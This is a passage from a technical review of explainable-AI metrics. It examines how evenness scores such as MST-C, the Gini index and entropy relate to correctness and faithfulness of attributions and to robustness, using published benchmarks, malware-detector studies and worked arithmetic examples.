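| LRP, ε rule | 131.3 | 119.1 | 120.1 |
| LRP, ε, γ and $z^B$ rules | 131.0 | 135.2 | 129.5 |
| LRP, ε, $z^+$ and flat rules | 144.7 | 140.0 | 135.5 |

Grad-CAM's lead is mostly due to its smaller hull. On ResNet34, it scores 2.28 times as high as Integrated Gradients. Neighboring pixels are at least one unit apart, so cohesion can't rise much above 1 when thousands of pixels are selected. Cohesion is already 0.81 for Integrated Gradients, so it can account for a factor of at most about 1.24. The average $\sqrt{A}$ is 124 for Grad-CAM and 220 for Integrated Gradients, a factor of 1.77.

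For the other five methods, the average $\sqrt{A}$ is between 203 and 222, close to the maximum of 223 for an image of this size. Their top pixels reach nearly every edge of the image, so most of the differences between these methods come from cohesion.

A higher score can also come from an artifact. The ε rule scores higher on ResNet34 than on the other networks. Mesgari and colleagues attribute this to ResNet34's shortcut connections, which break the map into isolated clusters and inflate the score.

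### Checking the published numbers

The units in the published table do not match the formula. The table labels the hull column as an area, but an area of 220 square pixels could not contain 10,035 pixels. The values must be square roots of areas, since 220² is 48,400, which is close to the area of the whole image.

The scores themselves are about 100 times too large for the formula. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet34, the average tree length is 12,463, so the formula gives

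$$316.8 \times \frac{10{,}035}{12{,}463} \times \frac{1}{220.07} \approx 1.16,$$

while the table gives 116.03. The other rows differ by about the same factor, so the comparison between methods still holds. Anyone who computes MST-C from the formula should multiply by 100 before comparing the result with the published scores.

Mesgari and colleagues also state that cohesion times spread can't fall below $1/\sqrt{hw}$ for an image of height $h$ and width $w$. This bound is about 141 in the table's units, but most of the averages are lower. The bound would hold only if cohesion were always at least 1.

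The variation in Grad-CAM's tree length on ResNet34 is harder to explain. If the number of selected pixels is constant, as Mesgari and colleagues say, no tree can be shorter than about 10,034. The average over 250 images is 10,052, so the standard deviation could be at most about 280, but the table gives 3,066. Zeros in the Grad-CAM maps might be the cause. If more than 80% of a map is zero, the 80th percentile is also zero, and the number of selected pixels may no longer be a fifth of the image. Selecting fewer pixels would tend to shrink the hull and raise the score.

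### Comparison with evenness and faithfulness

Across the 250 images, MST-C correlated positively with the Gini index, reaching 0.85 for one set of LRP rules on SimCLR, and negatively with entropy and Quantus's threshold count. The formulas do not guarantee these correlations, because MST-C ignores values once it has selected the top pixels, while the Gini index and entropy ignore positions. In these maps, concentrated values and compact layouts tended to occur together.

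MST-C did not correlate consistently with relevance rank accuracy or ROAD. Relevance rank accuracy checks whether the top pixels fall inside a marked region, while ROAD tests faithfulness by removing the top pixels and tracking the model's accuracy. Mesgari and colleagues conclude that a compact explanation may still misrepresent the model.

The MST-C paper presents pairs of maps with similar scores on an existing measure but different layouts as evidence that MST-C adds information. In one pair, the maps have "effective complexity" scores of 50,172 and 50,176, and MST-C scores of 160.58 and 124.94. The paper computes effective complexity with Quantus, which counts the pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold. The images have 50,176 pixels, so the two scores are close because nearly every pixel in both maps exceeded the threshold. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez instead define effective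 complexity by how many pixels are needed to keep the model's prediction stable. The paper didn't measure that number, so this pair can't show that MST-C adds anything to effective complexity as they define it.

The four-pixel arrangements already prove that maps with identical entropy and Gini scores can have very different layouts, so the argument for MST-C doesn't depend on this pair. The paper's other pairs, matched on entropy or the Gini index, illustrate the same point, although Mesgari and colleagues describe the differences as smaller.

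### A preference for blobs

Raising the percentile threshold from 10% to 90% changed most methods' scores only moderately, and the ranking of methods remained fairly stable. Grad-CAM's scores, however, rose sharply because its hull shrank much faster than its cohesion fell. Keeping every pixel would give any map a score of about 142. Excluding Grad-CAM, that is higher than all but one of the methods' average scores, even though selecting the whole image gives no information about which parts matter.

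Grad-CAM also benefits from its low resolution, because enlarging its coarse map turns each important cell into a solid patch. To test the effect of coarseness, Mesgari and colleagues applied LRP's flat rule to more and more of VGG-16's early layers. This rule spreads relevance evenly over the area that a neuron covers. The average score peaked at 307.73 with ten layers, close to the maximum of about 320 for a single solid block.

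However, they judged by eye that the best maps used the flat rule in only about one layer. They acknowledge that MST-C favors blob-like maps, but add that it can detect maps that are too fine-grained, and give the one-layer setting as their example. They therefore describe the same setting as both visually best and too fine-grained.

Mesgari and colleagues defend the preference for blobs by distinguishing legibility from understanding. They argue that a blurry map may be hard to understand, but its large connected areas and high contrast make it easy to read. In their abstract, they go further and claim that MST-C captures which heat maps people perceive as legible. They support this with example maps and comparisons with other metrics, and leave a user study to future work.

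## Does a score reflect the features the model uses?

With a baseline of zero, the correct attribution vector for the loan applicant is (6, 2, 1, −1). Reversing it gives (−1, 1, 2, 6), which credits the missed payment with 6 points towards approval and counts income against the applicant. Both vectors have a Gini index of 0.40 and an effective number of 2.97 features. Both also sum to 8, so a completeness check would not catch the error.

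No score that uses only the shares shows whether the attributions are assigned to the right features. For example, the absolute values 6, 2, 1 and 1 can be arranged over four features in 12 ways, and all 12 get the same score even though only one assigns the values correctly.

### How even should an attribution be?

According to Koenen and Wright (2024) in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, an ideal attribution in a linear model is proportional to each weight multiplied by its feature's value. For the loan, this attribution has a Gini index of 0.40. The table compares the correct vector with three wrong ones that also add up to 8. The last column shows each vector's total absolute error over the four features.

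| Attribution vector | Gini index | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1, −1), correct | 0.40 | 0 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 6 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, 1, 2, 6) | 0.40 | 16 |

The reversed vector has exactly the correct Gini index but the largest error, so a matching index doesn't show that an attribution is correct. An attribution whose index differs from that of the true contributions, such as 0.75 instead of 0.40, must be wrong for at least one feature, even if it is easy to read.

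The index should match its true value, which may be high or low and depends on the baseline. With the average applicant as the baseline, the correct vector (1, 1, 0, −1) has an index of 0.25.

### Ground truth in the model and in the picture

Researchers can't directly observe how much each feature contributes to a large neural network's output, so they look for cases where they know independently which features matter. Some choose the formula that produces the output or construct an input with a known effect on it. Others mark a region of an image, such as the outline of an animal or a tumor, and check whether the attributions fall inside it.

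A marked region shows where the object is, but the model may have used other parts of the image. Image classifiers can fail to recognize a cow on a beach, or label an empty green hillside as containing sheep. If a classifier identifies sheep by the grass, a faithful attribution will highlight the grass and score badly against an outline of the sheep.

Synthetic data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a network may learn a different rule from the one that generated the data. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue that true labels for an explanation require perfect knowledge of the model.

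### One formula, several correct answers

Koenen and Wright generated data from known formulas and trained networks on it. Their first example is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_1$ has a mean of 0, $X_2$ has a mean of 2, $X_3$ is uniform between −1 and 2, and $X_4$ is 1 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise 0. Suppose a network has learned this formula perfectly and receives the input (1, 2, 1, 1). The attributions below follow from the definitions of the methods.

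| Method | Attributions | Gini index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| Gradient times input | (1, 2, 2, 1) | 0.17 | 3.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1, 2, 1, 1) | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of feature means | (1, 0, 0.75, 0.6) | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Shapley values, relative to the average prediction | (1, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.56 | 1.9 |

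The model and input are the same in every row, yet the effective number of features ranges from 1.9 to 3.8. Each of the last three rows is correct for its own reference point. For example, the second feature contributes 2 compared with zero but nothing compared with its average, because its value equals its average. The gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline have the same Gini index but assign the largest attribution to different features.

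In their larger simulations, Koenen and Wright used 12 features with known additive effects and trained 200 networks for each setting. For each feature, they computed the correlation between its attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test inputs. The correlations were consistently high for approximate Shapley values and for Integrated Gradients with a suitable baseline. For the gradient, the correlations for continuous features varied widely around zero. This is expected for a linear effect, because the gradient is the same for every input while the true effect changes with the feature's value.

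A second test used 20 features, half of which had no effect, and checked whether the ten largest absolute attributions belonged to the ten features that mattered. The gradient was almost perfect for linear effects, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of feature means had clear weaknesses. It gives even a generally important feature an attribution near zero when that feature's value is near average.

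Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because their baselines differ. Neither test measures evenness, so a method could pass both and still get the features' shares of the total attribution wrong. The first test computes a correlation separately for each feature and allows any linear rescaling. Multiplying all of one feature's attributions by ten would leave every correlation unchanged while making the vectors far more concentrated. The second test uses only the order of the features.

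### A patch that does nothing

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) use the trained network to create features with a known role. They start with an image of random noise and adjust the pixels in a small patch until it has the effect they want. In their null-feature test, the first patch activates the class under study. They optimize a second patch to activate a different class while pushing its effect on the class under study towards zero, whether or not the first patch is present. A correct attribution for the class under study would therefore assign zero to the second patch.

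They also created pairs of patches in which either patch alone produces the same output as both together. They tested methods including Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards from the output.

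| Method | Attribution to the null patch | Correlation between two sufficient patches |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.221 |

Khakzar and colleagues describe the first measure as the null patch's attribution relative to the total. But DeepSHAP scores 1.03, and a share of absolute attributions can't exceed 1, so the values may instead be ratios of the null patch's attribution to the active patch's. If so, Integrated Gradients assigns the null patch about 35% of the two patches' combined attribution, and the gradient assigns it about 46%. These splits look close to even, although the model uses only the active patch.

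Whether a null patch truly does nothing depends on how well the optimization that produced it worked. Khakzar and colleagues found it difficult to balance its competing goals. The images are also mostly noise, which makes them very different from the network's training data.

### Features that duplicate each other

When either of two features is enough to produce the output, as with the alarm's two sensors, knowing the model perfectly doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them. An example is $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero.

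| Method | Attributions |
|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | (0, 0) |
| Gradient | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Smallest sufficient set | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |

The result is perfectly even, perfectly concentrated, or has no evenness score. Khakzar and colleagues prefer the even split because the two features play the same role. Extremal Perturbation instead tends to pick one of the two patches, which explains its strongly negative correlation. Picking one patch is reasonable for a different goal, finding how little of the image is enough to keep the prediction.

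A high correlation is harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation had the highest, but it also assigned a lot of attribution to the null patch, so Khakzar and colleagues warn that such methods may assign attribution to both patches only because they assign it to everything. The correlation would also be 1 if one patch always received nine times as much attribution as the other, so a high correlation doesn't show that the two patches receive equal amounts.

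Correlated columns in a table cause a related problem before anyone chooses a method. Suppose the lender's data again contains income twice, this time in identical columns. The model's total weight on income must be 0.1, but training can divide it in any way, and these three models make the same prediction for every applicant:

| Weights on the two columns | Contributions of all five features | Gini index |
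|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | (6, 0, 2, 1, −1) | 0.52 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | (3, 3, 2, 1, −1) | 0.24 |
| 0.3 and −0.2 | (18, −12, 2, 1, −1) | 0.53 |

A common training penalty, the sum of squared weights, is 0.005 for the even split and 0.01 for the first model, so it favors the even split. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for both. All three Gini indices are correct for their models, but they differ because of how training handled a redundant column. The signed contributions of the two columns add up to 6 in every case.

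Like effective complexity, Shapley values depend on how the method draws the unknown values. Suppose the model uses only the first of two identical income columns, and knowing the income raises the expected score by 6 points. With independent draws, knowing only the copy doesn't change the expected score, so the columns receive 6 and 0. With draws conditional on the known values, knowing either column raises the expected score by 6, because the two are identical, so each receives 3. Independent draws therefore show which column the model uses, while conditional draws show how informative each column is. Koenen and Wright simulated neither correlated features nor interactions, so their favorable results for Shapley methods don't cover this case.

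### Relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy

For images, the best-known scores against marked regions come from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Both require one non-negative value $a_i$ per pixel. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total that falls inside the marked region $M$:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} a_i}{\sum_{i} a_i}.$$

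Relevance rank accuracy depends on the ranking of the values, not their sizes. If the region contains $K$ pixels, the score is the fraction of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels in the image that lie inside the region.

Suppose a mask covers four pixels with attributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and every other pixel has an attribution of zero. Mass accuracy and rank accuracy are both 1. If the attribution of 6 is swapped with a zero just outside the mask, mass accuracy falls to 0.40 and rank accuracy to 0.75, but every evenness score stays the same.

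A correct map doesn't have to be highly concentrated. If the relevant object covers 400 pixels of a 224 × 224 image and the attribution is spread evenly over exactly those pixels, both accuracies are 1, but the normalized entropy is $\ln 400 / \ln 50{,}176 \approx 0.55$. If the object filled half the image, an equally accurate map would have a normalized entropy of 0.94. A map with all its attribution on one background pixel would have an entropy of 0 and a mass accuracy of 0.

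Entropy can still reveal one kind of error. A map that lies entirely inside a 400-pixel mask can't have a normalized entropy above 0.55, so a higher value proves that some attribution falls outside the mask. A map with a lower value may still have attribution outside it.

### What the CLEVR-XAI benchmark found

The benchmark uses 10,000 computer-generated images of three to ten simple objects on a gray surface. Each image comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?" Arras and colleagues know which object each question is about, so they can mark its pixels automatically. They wrote 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or locating several objects.

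A network trained to answer the questions was right on 98.2% of the simple ones. The table gives average results for the simple questions the network answered correctly.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
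| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients puts 97% of its attribution on objects but only 71% on the target object. The other 26% may not be an error, because a network may have to process several objects to find the tiny cyan one. Arras and colleagues suggest that attribution may also spread over more objects when the network's prediction is less certain. Among predictions with a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90. If they are right, some of the evenness in a map reflects the network's uncertainty.

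Grad-CAM produced the most compact maps in the tests by Mesgari and colleagues, but it is the least accurate method here. Its coarse maps work poorly on small targets, and its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55 for objects of at least 1,000 pixels.

Khakzar and colleagues argue that a network isn't guaranteed to use the features its designers intended, even with synthetic images. Arras and colleagues tried to address this by looking only at questions about color, where the answer is visible only on the object itself. On these questions, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87, close to the 0.85 for all simple questions. This makes the masks more credible, but the check relies on the attribution methods that the benchmark is meant to test. The masks also leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognize shapes.

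### When the baseline favors the mask

Arras and colleagues measured a mass accuracy of 0.71 for Integrated Gradients with an average-color baseline, which is gray for these images, but only 0.27 with a black baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a gray baseline gives the gray background almost no attribution, regardless of what the network computes there. Part of the improvement therefore comes from choosing a baseline that resembles the background.

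They also tuned each method on the benchmark, including how it combined the three color channels. Squaring the values usually gave the highest mass accuracy. If the 6 from the loan example lies inside a mask and the 2, 1 and 1 lie outside, squaring raises mass accuracy from 0.60 to 0.86 without changing the order of the pixels. More concentrated maps can therefore look more accurate for a reason unrelated to the model.

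The baseline matters for medical images too. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the same classifiers with different baselines in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025). Two baselines were counterfactuals, generated images of what the same patient might look like without the disease. One came from a variational autoencoder and the other from a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise. The table gives the share of attribution outside the marked disease region (1 minus mass accuracy). Manometry records pressure in the esophagus.

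| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Counterfactual, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Counterfactuals did best overall, but still left at least 60% of the attribution outside the mask. Geiger and colleagues prove that a perfect counterfactual would leave none there, because it would differ from the input only at the diseased pixels. This follows from the same multiplication that suppresses a gray background. The resulting map correctly explains the difference between the two images, but it can't show whether a classifier relies on anything they share.

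Imperfect counterfactuals also changed healthy tissue, so the gradient was still useful. When the explanation was just the difference between the input and the counterfactual, 87% to 97% of it fell outside the mask.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether the masks record what the classifiers use. Geiger and colleagues took the zero-baseline maps, deleted every attribution outside the mask, and removed pixels in order of the remaining attributions. If the classifiers relied on the marked regions, their confidence should have fallen quickly, but it didn't do so consistently on any of the three datasets. The classifiers may use information outside the masks, or the altered images may have confused them. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

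### Randomizing the model

A randomization test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The tester replaces or scrambles the network's weights and compares the attribution maps from before and after. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining the learned weights, though a change doesn't show that the map is correct.

The gradient and Grad-CAM did better than guided backpropagation on earlier randomization tests, but worse on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues argue that randomization tests are too far removed from the actual prediction, since they involve explaining a network that nobody would use. The null-patch results of Khakzar and colleagues partly agree with each ranking, as Grad-CAM did well but the gradient did worse than guided backpropagation. The tests also use different networks and tasks, so we can't tell from the conflict which test is at fault.

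Hedström and colleagues apply the same idea to the scores themselves in MetaQuantus, a framework for testing measures of explanation quality. It adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. Weak noise leaves the predicted class unchanged and should barely affect the score. Strong noise changes the predicted class and should make the score clearly worse. The table shows ImageNet results for the Gini index and entropy, averaged over three attribution methods. Every row uses a scale from 0 to 1, and the framework treats 1 as ideal.

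| Test | Gini, image noise | Gini, weight noise | Entropy, image noise | Entropy, weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores similar after weak noise | 0.519 | 0.588 | 0.170 | 0.221 |
| Scores different after strong noise | 0.745 | 0.445 | 0.965 | 0.792 |
| Same ranking of methods after weak noise | 0.870 | 0.862 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Original rated better than disrupted | 0.653 | 0.403 | 0.225 | 0.122 |
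| Average | 0.697 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.534 |

The Gini index scores 0.636 and entropy 0.562 when averaged over both kinds of noise. Hedström and colleagues therefore rate the Gini index as more reliable, but the average does not show what each test measures.

The first row is an average p-value from a test of whether two sets of scores differ. When they differ only by chance, p-values average about 0.5, so the Gini index's average is about what a stable score would give. Entropy's lower p-values may come from a tiny shift in the same direction for most images, which this test detects even when it is too small to matter. Entropy's ranking of the three attribution methods never changed, so weak noise can't have moved its scores far compared with the gaps between methods.

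The fourth row shows how often the original explanation scored better than the disrupted one. With strong noise in the weights, this happened in only 12% of cases for entropy and 40% for the Gini index. In the other cases, the scrambled network's explanation scored at least as well as the trained network's. A good complexity score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reflects anything the network learned.

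This test assumes that scrambling a network should make its attributions less concentrated. There is no obvious reason why it should, since a network with random weights might depend on a few pixels. A score could fail the fourth test and still measure evenness well, but it would not measure quality.

Comparing attributions with a marked region doesn't solve the problem. In the same tests, relevance mass accuracy, which makes this comparison, rated the original map higher in 57% of cases with image noise and 36% with weight noise.

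Faithfulness measures are another possible check, but they can contradict each other. In one example from Hedström and colleagues, two such measures ranked the same three attribution methods on the same network, and the gradient came first on one and last on the other.

The evenness score of a scrambled copy of the network would at least provide a reference point for the trained network's score. If the attributions have a Gini index of 0.70 for a trained classifier and 0.68 for its scrambled copy on the same images, nearly all of that concentration could come from the attribution method, the architecture and the images.

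## Do even attributions mean a more robust model?

Melis and colleagues found that malware with more even attributions was harder to disguise from a detector, and they suggest using evenness to choose robust detectors. Chalasani and colleagues trained classifiers to resist altered inputs and found that their attributions became more concentrated. The choice of score can't explain the conflict, since $\mathcal{E}_1$ in the first study is a rescaled version of the Gini index in the second. But the malware attacker adds a few features, while the attacker in the second study shifts every feature slightly. In a linear model, resisting the first attack favors even weights, while resisting the second can favor concentrated ones.

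### Evenly weighted classifiers

The case for evenness started with linear classifiers such as spam filters. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) credit earlier work, including a 2009 paper by Kolcz and Teo, with the proposal to spread the weights more evenly. They describe these early methods as heuristic, with no clear account of when even weights help.

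Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, derived the idea from a bound on how much an attacker can achieve with each change. Suppose a linear classifier computes $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ from features that are either 0 or 1. Changing $K$ features lowers the score by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights, so the average drop per change satisfies

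$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} |w|_{(k)} \le \max_j |w_j|,$$

where $|w|_{(1)}$ is the largest absolute weight, $|w|_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. If the absolute weights of $d$ features add up to 1, the largest is as small as possible when all of them equal $1/d$.

Their Sec-SVM is the weight-capped detector from the earlier malware examples. It is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. In tests on Drebin features, an attacker who knew the standard SVM completely could cut its detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app. Cutting Sec-SVM's rate to 60% took fifteen changes. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the standard SVM.

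### Correlations between evenness and robustness

Simulating attacks on a nonlinear classifier can take hundreds of thousands of iterations, whereas computing the gradient takes one evaluation per app. Melis and colleagues therefore tested whether the evenness of attributions could replace a simulated attack.

They used two collections of Android apps. Drebin has 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and Tesseract has 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious ones from 2014 to 2016. They trained five classifiers on each collection: a standard linear SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the only nonlinear one.

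The simulated attacker added a few features to each malicious app. The robustness measure averages $e^{-\ell}$ over different numbers of added features, where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on the altered app. The measure is close to 1 if the classifier still confidently recognizes the malware. The researchers correlated it with $\mathcal{E}_1$ and $\mathcal{E}_2$ for three attribution methods: the gradient, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

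The table gives the Pearson correlations between robustness and $\mathcal{E}_1$ for Integrated Gradients. For the four linear classifiers, gradient times input produces the same attributions and so the same correlations.

| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |

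Evenness accounts for about 79% of the variation in robustness when their correlation is 0.89, but only about 3% when it is 0.18. For ridge regression on Tesseract, the correlation between $\mathcal{E}_2$ and robustness is even weaker, at 0.10.

Melis and colleagues write that every p-value for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on Tesseract is below 0.01, but their table gives only p < 0.1 for most of the ridge results and for one of the linear SVM's correlations with $\mathcal{E}_2$. Even p < 0.1 may be wrong for ridge regression, because the other p-values in the table fit a sample of 100 apps, and with 100 apps a correlation of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.32.

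The plain gradient was a much worse indicator of robustness. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every app, so its evenness cannot correlate with robustness. For the RBF SVM, the correlation between robustness and $\mathcal{E}_1$ was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, where apps with more even gradients were easier to disguise. Melis and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient gives no reliable information about robustness.

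### Robust apps and robust classifiers

Each correlation in the table compares different apps under the same classifier. A developer choosing a detector needs to compare classifiers, but a strong correlation across apps doesn't show that the classifier with more even attributions is safer. The bound on the largest weight can't explain these correlations by itself, because a linear classifier applies the same weights to every app.

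Melis and colleagues also compared average evenness to the average detection rate with 1 to 50 added features. They report p-values mostly below 0.01 for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But they tested only five kinds of classifier, and one was designed to have even weights.

Simple arithmetic suggests why evenness might still track robustness across apps. Suppose a linear detector has no constant term and flags any app with a positive score. If all $m$ features present in an app have positive attributions under gradient times input, the score is the sum of those attributions. If no absent feature has a larger absolute weight, each change lowers the score by at most the largest attribution. To bring the score down to zero, the attacker therefore needs at least

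$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|}{\max_i |\phi_i|} = m \, \mathcal{E}_2$$

changes. This is the effective number of features of order infinity, so an app with many features can be harder to disguise than one with few, even if its attributions are less even.

Two of the published examples fit this pattern. Under Sec-SVM, an app from the FakeInstaller malware family has an $\mathcal{E}_2$ of 66.24%, against 52.70% for the Plankton app. Its attributions are also more even by $\mathcal{E}_1$, yet disguising it took only 31 added features, while the Plankton app took 39. The largest shares, 3.51% for FakeInstaller and 0.93% for Plankton, give effective numbers of about 28 and 108, which correctly rank Plankton as harder to disguise. Plankton's effective number is far above 39, partly because some of the app's attributions are negative, which makes its score smaller than the sum of their absolute values.

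The correlations use a fixed $m$ of 1,000, which makes $\mathcal{E}_2$ proportional to the effective number of features. They may therefore partly reflect how many features each app has.

### Adversarial training and concentrated attributions

Chalasani and colleagues studied adversarial training, which replaces each training example with a version altered to raise the model's loss as much as possible. The alteration can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, so its L-infinity norm is at most $\varepsilon$.

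Their theory covers one-layer networks, which include logistic regression. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the loss be $g(-y \sum_i w_i x_i)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. The most damaging alteration moves each feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts the prediction, and the loss becomes

$$g\Big( \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y \sum_i w_i x_i \Big).$$

The attacker can therefore use each weight to worsen the prediction, in proportion to the weight's absolute value. A weight is worth having only if its feature improves the prediction by more than that.

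The main theorem describes one step of training. The strength of a feature, $a_i$, is half the difference between its averages in the two classes. If the feature is independent of the others within each class, and its weight $w_i$ is nonzero and has the correct sign, the expected growth of $|w_i|$ is at most

$$c \, (|a_i| - \varepsilon),$$

where $c$ is the average slope of the loss and is never negative. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, a feature with a strength of 0.05 tends to lose weight. Under ordinary training, $\varepsilon$ is zero and even a weak feature can gain weight.

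Smaller weights affect the explanation because Integrated Gradients in a one-layer network divides the change in output among the features in proportion to $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$, so a feature with zero weight gets no attribution. The theorem describes the average direction of a single step, so it doesn't determine how concentrated the final weights will be.

Work on linear regression comes closer to describing the end result. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) finds that training against shifts of every feature produces sparse weights, much like the Lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) shows that adversarial training can be exactly equivalent to the Lasso or to ridge regression when there are fewer parameters than examples, the features are distributed symmetrically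 around zero, and $\varepsilon$ has a suitable value.

The size of $\varepsilon$ also affects whether training removes the right features. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) studies generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, adversarial training can recover which weights are truly zero only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

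### Tests on images and tables

Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether the effect extends to deep networks. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, and a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They also trained logistic regression models on two tabular datasets, one for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and one for detecting spam.

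The comparison method was L1 regularization, which adds the sum of absolute weights to the training loss. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index for Integrated Gradients compared with an ordinarily trained model, and how much it lowered accuracy on unaltered test data.

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
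| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Adversarial training made attributions more concentrated on all five datasets. Concentration measured with DeepSHAP rose by similar amounts on the two image datasets for which the paper reports it, 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST. The paper describes little or no loss of performance, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.7% loss on Fashion-MNIST.

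On the tabular data, L1 regularization did almost as well as adversarial training. The formula for the adversarial loss would suggest this, since it already contains the sum of absolute weights. On the images, the gain from adversarial training was about 4 to 15 times as large as the gain from L1 regularization. Chalasani and colleagues infer that concentrated attributions in a deep network don't necessarily come from sparse weights.

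Adversarial training is designed to make models robust, but the comparison reports accuracy only on unaltered data, so it doesn't show that the models with the highest Gini indices were the most robust. The CIFAR-10 model was trained against shifts of 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so its extra concentration is weak evidence of robustness to larger attacks. In the mushroom data, each column records whether a mushroom has a certain trait, so a shift of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any real mushroom. Adversarial training on this data can still act as a penalty on the weights, but it doesn't model a plausible attack.

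### The same two classifiers under two attacks

The conflict is easiest to resolve by comparing two linear classifiers, each with four features and no constant term. One has weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and the other (2, 0, 0, 0). Both give the input (3, 1, 1, 1) a score of 6, and an attacker wants to reduce that score to zero.

If the attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible drop is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker can instead change the features by a total of at most $B$, the largest possible drop is $B$ times the largest absolute weight, which the attacker achieves by changing only the feature with that weight.

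| | Weights (1, 1, 1, 1) | Weights (2, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index, gradient times input | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 2 |
| Largest absolute weight | 1 | 2 |
| Shift of every feature needed | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total change needed | 6 | 3 |

The concentrated classifier withstands a shift twice as large in every feature, but only half as much total change. Both findings can therefore be right for linear models, and an evenness score alone can't determine which classifier is more robust, because that depends on the attack.

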